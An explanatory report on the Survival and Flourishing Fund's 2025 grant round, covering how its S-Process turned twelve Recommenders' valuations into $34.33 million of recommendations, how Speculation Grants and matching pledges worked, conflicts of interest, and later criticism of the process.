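# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round

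## What was the 2025 round, and was it SFF's largest?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for charities, research groups and companies concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. In 2025 it ran one round, in which twelve evaluators advised a single donor, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, on which organisations to fund. Most of the money was for work on risks from artificial intelligence. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations totalling $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10–20 million. The round was larger than any before it, but the main round of 2026 has since surpassed it. Whether 2025 was also SFF's largest year up to then depends on how one counts the grants of 2023.

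### SFF, SFC and Jaan Tallinn

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund" on its home page, mainly advises donors. It collects applications, finds people to evaluate them and publishes recommendations, and donors decide whether to follow them. It also has a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, from which SFF can recommend donations. SFF started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which got the money from Tallinn's donations. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of that initiative and an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up SFF with Tallinn's backing and helped devise its grant-making method.

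Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) builds the evaluation software and runs the rounds. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, is a software engineer who joined in 2023. Some grants also pass through SFC.

Tallinn helped build Skype, the internet-calling service. Fortune (2025) reported on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who maps the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. She traces much of their money to a small group of donors, in which she includes Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. By her count, the group has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

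SFF's stated reason for letting a large donor delegate grant choices is practical. In a 2024 job advertisement for an engineer, reproduced in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF presented its software as a way for philanthropists to delegate discussion and deliberation to advisers they trust. The evaluators change regularly and may support applications outside the priorities Tallinn publishes. Donors in an SFF round may also make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse, and in 2025 Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

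SFF gives several terms specific meanings. The Funder is the person or body whose money a round distributes, and Tallinn was the only one in 2025. Recommenders evaluate applications in panels called Tracks. The Main Track had six Recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", calculates grant amounts from the Recommenders' valuations and the Funder's trust in each Recommender. A Speculation Grant is a faster grant that an applicant can receive before the round ends. SFF later deducts it from the recommended amount, and its approval also makes the application eligible for evaluation. A Matching Pledge, new in 2025, is money that the Funder pays only as the recipient raises outside donations.

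### The calendar

SFF called for applications, evaluated them and published the results all in 2025. The results announcement doesn't give the exact day of the application deadline or of its own publication. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), published after the main results, recommends additional grants for other donors to make, beyond what Tallinn was funding. It dates the Recommenders' work to "earlier this year". Four recipients of Matching Pledges had until December 31, 2025 to raise the donations that would release the pledged money.

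The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that a round takes about six to eight months. For the 2026 Main Round, it set an application deadline of April 22 and expected to announce recommendations in September. It offers Speculation Grants partly because of that wait, and most organisations whose requests succeed receive the money within a month of approval.

### How much of the $34.33 million was money in hand

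The headline total includes grants that had already reached their recipients when SFF published the results, grants awaiting payment, and grants that depended on donations not yet made.

| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended, payment pending | $18.42m |
| Matching Pledges, conditional on outside donations | $8.83m |
| Already paid as Speculation Grants | $6.15m |
| Matching Pledges first awarded as Speculation Grants, also conditional | $0.88m |
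| Awarded as Speculation Grants, payment pending | $0.05m |
| **Total recommended** | **$34.33m** |
| Speculation Grants paid in excess of recommendations | $0.59m |
| **Total SFF expected the round to distribute** | **$34.92m** |

By calculation from these figures, about 18% of the recommended total had reached recipients by the announcement, and about 28% was conditional on matching.

The $0.59 million comes from SFF's rule for reconciling early grants with final ones. If a Speculation Grant was smaller than the eventual recommendation, SFF deducted it, so the organisation's total equalled the recommendation. If it was larger, the organisation kept the Speculation Grant and received nothing more. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, was awarded a Speculation Grant of $433,911, but its final recommendation was only $289,000. Seven recipients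 had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, and the excesses add up to $589,911, which accounts for the whole item (calculated from SFF's list of recipients).

Recommended amounts may also differ from the amounts paid for reasons unrelated to matching. Tallinn makes the grants that SFF recommends, and SFF warned that some recommendations might never become grants if they proved too difficult or slow for him to complete. It expected to add other recommendations as details became clear. Some details could also change, including the choice of fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives money for a project without charitable status of its own).

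For example, the round recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. This consisted of an ordinary grant of $1,440,000, a Speculation Grant of $95,000 and a Matching Pledge of $500,000. In mid-November 2026, more than four months after the deadline for raising the matching donations, SFF's home page still listed the award as $1,535,000 plus a $500,000 pledge. The entry records what SFF recommended and does not show whether the AI Futures Project claimed the pledge.

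### Was it the largest?

SFF has published a total and an advance estimate for each of its rounds since 2019. The total is the amount distributed for older rounds, and the amount SFF expected to be distributed for rounds from the second half of 2023 onward. The comparable 2025 figure is therefore $34.92 million, not $34.33 million. The last column below is each total divided by the upper end of the estimate, or by the estimate itself where SFF gave a single number.

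| Round | Estimate | Total | Total ÷ top of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1–2m | $2.01m | 1.0 |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8–1.5m | $1.82m | 1.2 |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5–3m | $3.625m | 1.2 |
| 2021-H1 | $9–10m | $9.756m | 1.0 |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12m | $9.609m | 0.8 |
| 2022-H1 | $5–10m | $8.063m | 0.8 |
| 2022-H2 | $8m | $10m | 1.3 |
| 2023-H1 | $10m | $21m | 2.1 |
| 2023-H2 (with Lightspeed Grants) | $9–21m | $21.29m | 1.0 |
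| 2024 | $5–15m | $19.86m | 1.3 |
| 2024, hardware guarantees | $1–4m | $4.1m | 1.0 |
| 2025 | $10–20m | $34.92m | 1.7 |
| 2026 Main Round | $14–28m | $63.64m | 2.3 |

The 2025 round was SFF's largest single round up to that point. It was about 64% larger than the next largest, in late 2023, and came to as much as SFF's first six rounds combined (both calculations). Unlike earlier rounds, its total includes Matching Pledges, which are conditional on recipients raising matching funds. Removing both pledge items leaves about $25.2 million, a calculation that assumes no recipient raised any matching money. That is still more than any earlier round, and slightly more than the two 2024 rounds combined.

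Exceeding the estimate was much less unusual. All seven rounds since late 2022 have finished above the top of their estimated range, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a factor of two. The first round of 2023 exceeded its range by a larger proportion than the 2025 round did. SFF's estimates seem to be cautious statements of what Tallinn is prepared to give rather than upper limits.

SFF used to run two rounds in most years, so comparing years gives a different result from comparing rounds. The two rounds of 2023 came to about $42.3 million, more than 2025. But $9.62 million of that came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate grant programme whose recommendations SFF included in its announcement at Tallinn's request. Without it, 2023 comes to about $32.7 million, a little less than 2025. This figure is approximate because some of Lightspeed's recommendations overlapped with Speculation Grants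 that SFF or SFC had already paid. SFF explained in its results for late 2023 that it attributed this overlap differently in the recommended and distributed totals.

SFF's two 2024 rounds totaled only about $24 million. Round totals exclude grants from the Initiative Committee, however, which SFF created in 2024 to make grants without applications. The evidence for a record in 2025 is therefore stronger for the round than for the year.

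### The 2026 round

SFF's 2026 Main Round broke the 2025 record. By mid-November 2026, SFF had published the round's results and expected to distribute $63.64 million, about 1.8 times the 2025 figure. Before the round, it had expected to distribute only $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds. Three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were to follow by the end of November with an estimated $2–4 million each, so the 2026 total should be higher still.

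Tallinn probably did not nearly double his giving. SFF's call for applications named him as the only Funder, but the results name both him and Moskovitz. Most entries give two amounts in the same order as the two names. If the first amount is Tallinn's and the second Moskovitz's, then Tallinn's recommended share is about $34.1 million, including about $9.0 million in Matching Pledges, and Moskovitz's is about $29.0 million (calculations from SFF's list). The pledge marks support this reading, since they appear only beside first amounts and beside the amounts in entries that name Tallinn alone. The two shares add up to about half a million dollars less than the announced total. Speculation Grants that exceeded the recommendations produced a gap of roughly this size in 2025.

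On that reading, Tallinn's part of the 2026 Main Round was almost the same as the $34.33 million of 2025, and nearly all of the growth came from the second Funder. The portion in pledges was also almost the same as in 2025.

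## How did twelve people's judgments become grants?

An applicant in the S-Process can receive money because a single recommender values its work highly, even if the others disagree.

Nine of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 made their names public. The six on the Main Track were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Nathan Labenz, a podcast host; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks at Cambridge; and two people who stayed anonymous. The Fairness Track consisted of three AI ethics and policy researchers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman. The three on the Freedom Track were Nell Watson, an AI ethicist; Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI; and one person who stayed anonymous.

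### Getting into the round

Applicants used one form to apply to the round and request a Speculation Grant. The requests went to "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser trusts to approve early grants on their own judgment. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, there were about 40 Speculators in February 2025, with about $20 million to give in total. A Speculator could approve a grant within a week of the request, or wait until two weeks after the round's deadline to see who else had applied.

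Even applicants who were in no hurry for money needed this approval to guarantee an evaluation. In the previous round, the threshold was $10,000 in Speculation Grants, which Mowshowitz found to be a strong filter for quality (*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, 2024). The 2025 results are consistent with the same threshold, since the smallest Speculation Grant on SFF's list is $10,000. A Recommender can also add an application that no Speculator backed, but SFF says this is rare. Six of the 88 entries on the 2025 list show no Speculation Grant.

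Speculators have a reason to guess what the Recommenders will like. SFF's documentation gives the example of Alice, who starts with a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for an organisation. When the round ends, the software uses the Recommenders' valuations to score that grant against the most valuable dollar in the round. Suppose her $50,000 grant is worth as much as $33,000 of such dollars. Tallinn chooses the total amount to put back into the Speculators' budgets. If he chooses three times the combined score of all their grants, Alice's budget gains $99,000, bringing it to $249,000. She never receives any of this money herself. She can still back projects the Recommenders will probably dislike, but she would then have a smaller budget later.

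Five of the nine named Recommenders (Soares, Mowshowitz, Watson, Solaiman and Gyevnár) were also on SFF's list of Speculators in February 2025. When the software scores a Speculator's grants, it leaves out any valuations that person entered as a Recommender.

### Valuing the next dollar

The Recommenders received about 120 proposals in 2025. For each one that interested them, they drew a marginal value function, a curve showing how much the next dollar is worth once the applicant has received a given amount. The curve can fall or stay level but never rise.

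The shape of the value curve affects who gets money. In the 2021 round, Recommenders set the value of the first dollar (*v*), the amount beyond which more money would be useless (*L*), and how sharply the curve bent in between. With the default straight line, the dollar after the first *x* is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*L*). For an applicant that could use only $100,000, the value of another dollar therefore fell to zero at $100,000. For one that could use $500,000, it was still 80% of its starting value at that point, so asking for more made even a small grant easier to get.

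By 2024 the software accepted curves made of several straight segments. Mowshowitz noted that this let a Recommender give an applicant's first $100,000 a very high priority and anything further almost none. He had pointed out after the 2021 round that the system rewarded inflated requests, and he now checked the applications for them and marked them down.

Recommenders revised their curves as they talked to each other and learned more. In 2024 each track held three or four meetings of three hours, and recommenders read applications and interviewed applicants between meetings. The software helped them choose what to discuss by showing where they disagreed most.

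Tallinn drew curves too, but his described the value of giving each Recommender the next dollar to direct. He could change them during the round as he saw how the Recommenders reasoned, so the Recommenders didn't know until the end how much money they would direct. In 2021, the largest amount directed by a Recommender was about twice the smallest. In 2025, the average was about $2.6 million per Recommender, excluding the money directed by the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

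### From curves to dollars

The software allocates money in turns. In the version Mowshowitz described in 2024, each Recommender gives $1,000 per turn to whichever application has the highest marginal value on their own curves, counting what everyone has already given it. The turns continue until the budgets run out. SFF's 2025 announcement describes the same kinds of input but not the turns. It mentions one addition, extra weight for applicants who accepted Matching Pledges.

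In a hypothetical example, recommenders A and B take turns, and each directs $100,000. Three projects, P, Q and R, can each use up to $100,000, and every dollar up to that limit is worth the same.

| Project | Value per dollar to A | Value per dollar to B | Average | Allocation by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 | $100,000, all from A |
| Q | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | $100,000, all from B |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | $0 |

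A puts every $1,000 into P, and B puts every $1,000 into Q. R gets nothing, although it has the highest average and is the only project that both like. A committee that spent the same $200,000 by average score would fund R first and then P, and Q would get nothing.

SFF partly addresses cases like R with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves average those of all the Recommenders, with each having equal influence. If it had $100,000 of its own in the example, it would give it all to R.

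In 2025 the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and gave money to 31 of the 88 entries (calculations from SFF's list). It provided $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, an AI safety research group, and $402,000 of the $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio got all of its $754,000 from the Main Track. A zero from the Synthetic Mean Recommender doesn't prove that the average opinion of an applicant was low, because enthusiasts may already have given the applicant most of what it could use, so that another dollar was worth little on the averaged curve.

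The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the system to favour what at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and it warns readers not to take the recommendations as the group's average opinion. According to Mowshowitz, finding a champion is mostly what matters for an applicant.

Tallinn made the final decisions, and SFF's announcement gives only the amounts after any adjustments he made, so the size of his changes is unknown. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could credibly tell people the decisions were out of his hands, and so avoid being a constant target for fundraising. His separation from the decisions is only partial, since he also decides how much weight each Recommender gets.

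### When Recommenders object

If one enthusiastic Recommender is enough to get a project funded, some grants will go to projects that other Recommenders think are a mistake. SFF lets Recommenders publicly disendorse a recommendation. One asterisk on the list means one Recommender did so, and two asterisks mean two or more did.

Only two entries had asterisks in 2025. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two asterisks and a recommendation of $667,000. Zig Zag Technology had one asterisk and $30,000. SFF published neither the objectors' names nor their reasons. All of Zig Zag's money came from the Freedom Track, as one would expect of a project with few supporters. Ovelle's support seems to have gone beyond a single champion, since $108,000 of its money came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and the rest from the Main Track.

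Under the turn-taking rule, a Recommender who thinks a project is harmful can disendorse it, argue against it, or lower its average by giving it a low value, but cannot cancel money that someone else directs to it.

This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project can go ahead if just one of several people who can each act alone misjudges it. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a post by a 2026 Recommender, describes it as a possible but weak reason to prefer a conventional foundation. The author thinks it is generally good to fund the best projects from several perspectives, and accepts that foundations tend to be cautious and reflect a single viewpoint.

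The post also reports a defence by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He argues that foundation staff share a reputation and so have an incentive to present a united front to the donor, while evaluators with different worldviews will criticise each other's choices in front of the donor. The author was initially unconvinced, because Recommenders compete for the Funder's trust and so have an incentive to tell him what he wants to hear. Both effects could occur at once, and the 2025 results are not enough to separate them.

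### How much did the Recommenders know?

Most public evidence on the quality of the decisions comes from Recommenders' own accounts, none of which measures what the grants achieved. Mowshowitz, the Recommender who has written most about 2025, worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He thought relying heavily on heuristics was inevitable.

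In 2024, by his own account, he read most applications once, looked at some of the supporting documents, and moved on if the applicant seemed unlikely to beat his other options. He sometimes spoke to stronger candidates by phone for 30 to 60 minutes. He was most confident when he had a signal that was hard to fake, such as excellent work he could check himself or a recommendation from someone he trusted. He acknowledged that this favours insiders, and though he tried to correct for it, he doubted he had done enough.

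In 2025 Mowshowitz again gave low priority to training programmes and other work that builds up the field, partly because he expected other Recommenders to support it. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, did receive $289,000, all from the Main Track rather than his own track. But relying on such expectations can leave work unfunded if every Recommender assumes another will support it.

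### The 2026 critique and SFC's reply

The most detailed criticism of the process is about the 2026 round. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Main Track Recommender from that round, whom commenters call Zach, described bad software, too much work and slow decisions. Ethan Ashkie of SFC replied in the comments to many of these points.

| Complaint about 2026 | SFC's reply |
|---|---|
| SFF said the job would take 30 hours, but the required tasks alone took much longer. | Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. |
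| The software had many bugs and regularly deleted changes. | The edit log showed one of the author's notes reverted and three cut short, all recoverable. A bug that blocked the skimming task affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of the report. |
| AI-generated names for applications were confusing or wrong. | People assigned the names by hand, because many organisations have similar names. |
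| Recommenders had poor means of dividing up the work. | They could mark their interest and claim proposals in the app. |
| Applicants waited five months from the deadline for a decision. | Speculation Grants exist for speed, and Speculators approved over $8 million of them in April and May. |
| The application was too long, and applicants had to explain why they needed money quickly even if they did not. | The question about urgency is optional and on the same form. A shorter form would attract more low-effort applications. |
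| SFF apparently did not interview its users. | SFC does interview them, and more interviews would be useful. |

The reply corrects some details but does not rebut much of the complaint. Ashkie conceded that SFC doesn't consistently deliver polished, bug-free software, and another Recommender from the same round endorsed everything in the post. Zach's overall verdict was still fairly favourable. Zach thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and that SFF did far more good than having no such fund. The "more than half" estimate is Zach's personal guess, made before the 2026 grants were final.

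The workload complaint very probably also applies to 2025. Ashkie said that the 2026 Recommenders had about 80 more proposals to skim but that the required work was otherwise the same. If the 30-hour estimate also held in 2025 and meetings took nine hours, the minimum in 2024, a Recommender would have had about 25 minutes for each of the 50 proposals that required an opinion, with no time left to skim the rest. Mowshowitz's long hours suggest that this was too little.

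The wait is also part of the annual schedule. Whether the 2025 software had the same faults is less clear, because Zach's examples are all from 2026. Zach also objects to new eligibility rules meant to limit funding for advocacy, but nothing in the post indicates that they applied in 2025.

Another complaint is about the curves. Zach described an experienced colleague who initially drew curves that placed no value on any funding beyond $1.7 million per applicant, then changed some of them when challenged. A commenter who thought he might be that colleague replied that the figures made more sense in context. The 2025 Recommenders used the same kind of curve, so similar mistakes were possible.

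Zach also complained that SFF lacks institutional memory, because nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Ashkie's reply did not address this. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* makes the same charge more strongly, and a commenter there called it an overstatement, saying that three to six Recommenders typically return each year and that SFC's paid staff and the 30 to 40 Speculators provide further continuity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) supports the claim about Recommenders for 2025, since it lists Mowshowitz, Watson and Solaiman, who all returned that year. It lists none of the four named Main Track members of 2025, although anonymous members may have returned. The complaint is probably still partly right, because returning participants do not replace someone whose job is to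 keep track of an organisation.

Zach hoped that SFF's funders would move to a system Habryka was building. Habryka's organisation has since launched it as Lightcone Commons, which has shorter applications and pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate to them.

### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people qualified to judge AI safety organisations work at one. The clearest example in 2025 was MIRI, which now mainly campaigns for an international agreement to halt AI progress. MIRI received the third-largest recommendation of the round, $1,607,000, and two of its leaders, Bourgon and Soares, sat on the Main Track.

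SFF's 2025 announcement does not explain how the round handled conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on each one. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not direct money to that applicant. The evaluation software has since included a similar step, in which Recommenders disclose possible conflicts and their colleagues vote on whether to recuse them.

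The published amounts are consistent with such a rule. Only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation came from the Main Track. The other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, where neither Bourgon nor Soares sat, and none came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. If the 2021 rule still applied, the $46,000 came from the other four Main Track members. Mowshowitz, one of the three on the Freedom Track, wrote that he strongly believed MIRI deserved funding even where he disagreed with its approach, but he did not say how much of the money came from his recommendation.

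Lightcone Infrastructure, which received a recommendation of $1,311,000, also had close ties to the process. Habryka co-designed the Speculation Grants system with Andrew Critch and is a Speculator. Mowshowitz sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation and told his readers that he had a conflict, while naming Lightcone his top choice for donations. The Main Track contributed $1,245,000 and the Freedom Track only $26,000, which may be because Mowshowitz recused himself or because the Main Track met most of the need.

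These figures give no evidence that anyone steered money to their own organisation, but outsiders cannot fully check this because SFF's announcement lists no recusals and breaks the grants down by track, not by person. Recommenders may publish their own valuations as long as they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy.

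## How did the matching pledges work, and how much depended on them?

Applicants could choose to receive part of any recommended funding as a Matching Pledge. Those who opted in got extra weight in the round, but risked never collecting the money that depended on outside donations. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists several aims for the programme, including bringing more donors into the fields SFF supports, making recipients less dependent on the round, and letting other donors influence how much an organisation gets.

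### What applicants chose

An applicant chose a matching rate from 0.25 to 4, which was the number of dollars Tallinn would pay for each outside dollar. It also named a baseline amount to receive as an ordinary grant before any of the money became a pledge, a target for outside donations, and a deadline for raising them. The deadline could be the end of any quarter from December 31, 2025 to September 30, 2026. The applicant could also exclude particular donors from the match, so that an organisation with one large regular supporter could use it to find new ones.

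The largest pledge an applicant could receive was its target multiplied by its rate. The part of a recommendation up to the baseline was an ordinary grant, the part above the baseline was a pledge, up to that maximum, and anything beyond that was again an ordinary grant. SFF gives the example of an imaginary Beta Institute with a baseline of $35,000, a rate of 2x and a target of $50,000, so its largest possible pledge is $100,000.

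| Total recommendation | Ordinary grant | Matching Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

SFF deducted any Speculation Grant from the ordinary part of the recommendation first, and from the pledge only if the Speculation Grant was larger than the ordinary part. With a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a total recommendation of $100,000, the Beta Institute would get another $15,000 as an ordinary grant and keep the whole $65,000 pledge.

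At the end of each quarter, recipients could send SFF their donor acknowledgments and ask for the matching money. They didn't need to reach their full target, but each quarterly payment had to be at least $10,000. To qualify for that minimum, a recipient needed $5,000 of outside donations at a matching rate of 2x, $10,000 at 1x or $40,000 at 0.25x. The minimum mattered most to the smallest recipients. Modeling Cooperation, which builds quantitative tools for AI governance research, had a pledge of $26,000 at 1x and told donors that it had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any of it. The pledges were not legally binding, and Tallinn made the final decision on each payment.

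### The leverage multiplier

The extra weight came from a number that SFF calls the leverage multiplier. SFF outlines the calculation in six steps:

1. Work out how much each organisation would receive if there were no matching.
2. Use the Recommenders' marginal value functions to find the value of that money.
3. Find the expected value again, now including the outside dollars attributed to the pledge.
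4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2. This is the multiplier, and it is 1 for an organisation with no pledge.
5. Multiply each Recommender's curve for the organisation by the multiplier.
6. Allocate the money again, using the new curves.

The simplest case is an applicant with a baseline of zero, whose whole recommendation is a pledge that it will certainly claim in full. At a rate of *r*, each dollar from Tallinn comes with 1/*r* dollars from other donors. If every dollar the applicant receives is equally valuable, the multiplier is 1 + 1/*r*, which is 1.25 at a rate of 4x, 2 at 1x and 5 at 0.25x.

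A less generous match therefore earned more weight. To collect $100,000 at 0.25x, an organisation has to raise $400,000 elsewhere, and the calculation attributes all of that to the pledge. At 4x it has to raise only $25,000. But donors have less reason to respond to an offer of 25 cents on the dollar, so the low rate was most attractive to organisations that already expected large donations.

The differences are much smaller if each additional dollar is worth less than the one before. In the last column below, the first dollar is worth 1, and the value of each additional dollar falls linearly to zero at $400,000. The applicant receives $100,000 in the first allocation, all of it as a pledge. The figures are calculations from SFF's outline.

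| Matching rate | Outside money needed to claim $100,000 | Multiplier, constant value | Multiplier, falling value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | $25,000 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 1x | $100,000 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 5 | 2.29 |

At 0.25x, the outside donations bring this applicant's funding above what it can use, and much of the $400,000 therefore adds nothing to the multiplier.

A high baseline also reduces the effect, because only the pledged part brings in outside money. If value stayed constant and the pledge were fully claimed, the Beta Institute's multiplier would be about 1.33 for a first allocation of $100,000 and 1.2 for $250,000. For $20,000 it would be 1, since none of that money would be a pledge.

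The calculation also uses an estimate of how much of its pledge each organisation will claim. If unclaimed money counts for nothing, a pledge-only applicant that expects to claim half of a 1x pledge has a multiplier of 1, so it gains nothing by opting in. If it expects to claim half of a 0.25x pledge, its multiplier is still 2.5, again assuming constant value. SFF doesn't explain in its outline who makes these estimates, or what happens when an applicant gets nothing in the first allocation, in which case step 4 would divide zero by zero.

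The people whose judgments went into this calculation probably did not always understand it. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach called matching a fine idea but its implementation "a mess". In the 2026 round, SFF explained the details only at the end, and Zach guessed that most Recommenders didn't really understand them. Several had probably left the matching settings at their defaults, and Zach thought those defaults might be systematically wrong. Zach also argued that applicants could not predict how opting in would affect their funding.

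Zach did not try to justify these claims, and Ashkie's reply did not mention matching. None of this is direct evidence about 2025, but the programme was new that year, so the Recommenders had no earlier round to learn from and probably did not find it much easier.

### Who had pledges

The $8.83 million in Matching Pledges went to 29 recipients, and the five largest pledges made up more than half of it.

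| Recipient | Pledge | Rate | Deadline | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 1x | Dec 31, 2025 | $1,392,000 |
| PIBBSS | $994,000 | 1x | Jun 30, 2026 | $994,000 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | 1x | Mar 31, 2026 | $928,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | Sep 30, 2026 | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $696,000 | 0.25x | Sep 30, 2026 | $2,784,000 |

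Of the 29 recipients, 22 chose a rate of 1x. FAR AI, GovAI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project chose 0.25x. Only two recipients chose a rate above 1x.

Recipients had to raise about $15.4 million in total to claim all 29 pledges, including $9.1 million for the four pledges matched at 0.25x (calculated from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of pledges). The true requirement was higher because the list leaves out the $0.88 million in pledges first awarded as Speculation Grants.

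SFF does not identify the organisations that held this money, but fundraising appeals reveal some of them. MIRI and Palisade advertised matches equal to their listed pledge plus their Speculation Grant, and Lightcone's figures add up the same way. The three Speculation Grants total $570,000, about two-thirds of the $0.88 million. Matching them would require a further $1.02 million in donations, bringing the total needed to at least $16.5 million.

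For 12 of the 29 recipients, including all five in the table, everything beyond the Speculation Grant was conditional. For MIRI and Palisade, the Speculation Grant seems to have been conditional too, so they had no guaranteed money from the round.

How much the match mattered depended on the organisation's other funding. In its appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million and end the year with $10 million in reserves, even if it raised nothing more. Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025) reported only about seven months of funding in December 2025, and presented the match as a way to keep operating through 2026 and hire more staff.

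### Did the pledges bring in new money?

A match can raise the total that an organisation receives without changing what anyone else gives. SFF's rules did little to separate new donations from ones that would have come anyway. To qualify, a donation had to arrive after SFF announced the pledge and before the deadline, and it could not come directly or indirectly from Tallinn or SFF. It still counted if the donor had promised it before the announcement or had never heard of the pledge. Donations from foundations and companies counted as well as those from individuals.

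These rules make the pledges easier to administer, since nobody has to prove why a donor gave. They can also make the leverage multiplier too high. If half of the outside donations matched at 0.25x would have arrived anyway, the simple multiplier of 5 should be 3. SFF's outline mentions an adjustment for unclaimed pledges, but none for donations that the pledge did not cause.

The problem could be large in the case of FAR AI, which needed about $2.9 million from other donors to claim its whole pledge. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the organization obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Schmidt Sciences. Less than a tenth of that would have been enough, if the money arrived in the right period and FAR AI had not excluded those donors. Foundations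 are unlikely to have committed such sums because of a 25% match worth at most $719,000.

The best evidence that a pledge attracted donations comes from MIRI, which was running its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, enough to secure the full match of $1,607,000. MIRI had received $514,853 before December 25. The remaining $1,287,584 arrived in, or was credited to, the last week of the year, including $582,427 on December 31 alone. MIRI credits donors who rallied to secure the full match.

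That explanation is plausible. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, very close to the amount it needed, as one would expect if donors were trying to fill the match. But December 31 is also the end of the US tax year, when many people donate, and MIRI had published a bestselling book that autumn. MIRI estimates that 195 new donors gave 38% of the money, which works out to about $685,000, and 155 returning donors gave the rest. We can't tell how much of either group's giving was due to the pledge without a similar fundraiser that had no match. The pledge probably brought in some new money and made other donors give sooner.

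Much larger gifts followed without any match. In early 2026, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave it $10 million.

Lightcone Infrastructure's listed match rate was 25%, but it advertised 12.5% because it would receive only half of the match in cash. Tallinn and SFC had helped pay for its settlement with the estate of the bankrupt FTX exchange, on the understanding that Tallinn would later withhold half of his recommended grants to Lightcone until the withheld amounts reached $1.29 million. If Lightcone raised $2.6 million, it would receive $325,000 in cash, and the other half of the match would count towards that $1.29 million. It needed at least $1.4 million to avoid shutting down, so the match could have covered only a small part of that.

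By June 2026, after its deadline, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 raised on one donation site. If all of that qualified, it would release about $182,000 in cash. Lightcone also took donations elsewhere, so the final figure could be higher.

The results for other recipients are less complete. One donation page for Palisade Research showed $52,667 in May 2026, a small fraction of the $1,133,000 it needed, but that page did not cover the whole fundraiser. AI Safety Camp, which runs research programmes for people entering the field, told donors before its March deadline that up to $50,000 of its $110,000 match remained, which implies that earlier donations had used about $60,000. It asked donors to email their receipts and agree to let SFF contact them.

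All the deadlines had passed by September 30, 2026, but SFF has not published a total for the pledges that recipients claimed. There are no published figures for PIBBSS, GovAI or FAR AI either.

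## Which tracks and organisations did the money go to?

The Freedom Track received a surprisingly large share of the round's money. SFF had expected the track's three Recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed almost as much as the six on the Main Track.

### Why SFF added two Tracks

SFF created the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) explains that in today's politics, some values have champions mainly on the left or mainly on the right, so a process that looks for bipartisan consensus can neglect them even if everyone would benefit from them. A separate Track lets strong proponents of a value apply to reviewers who share it.

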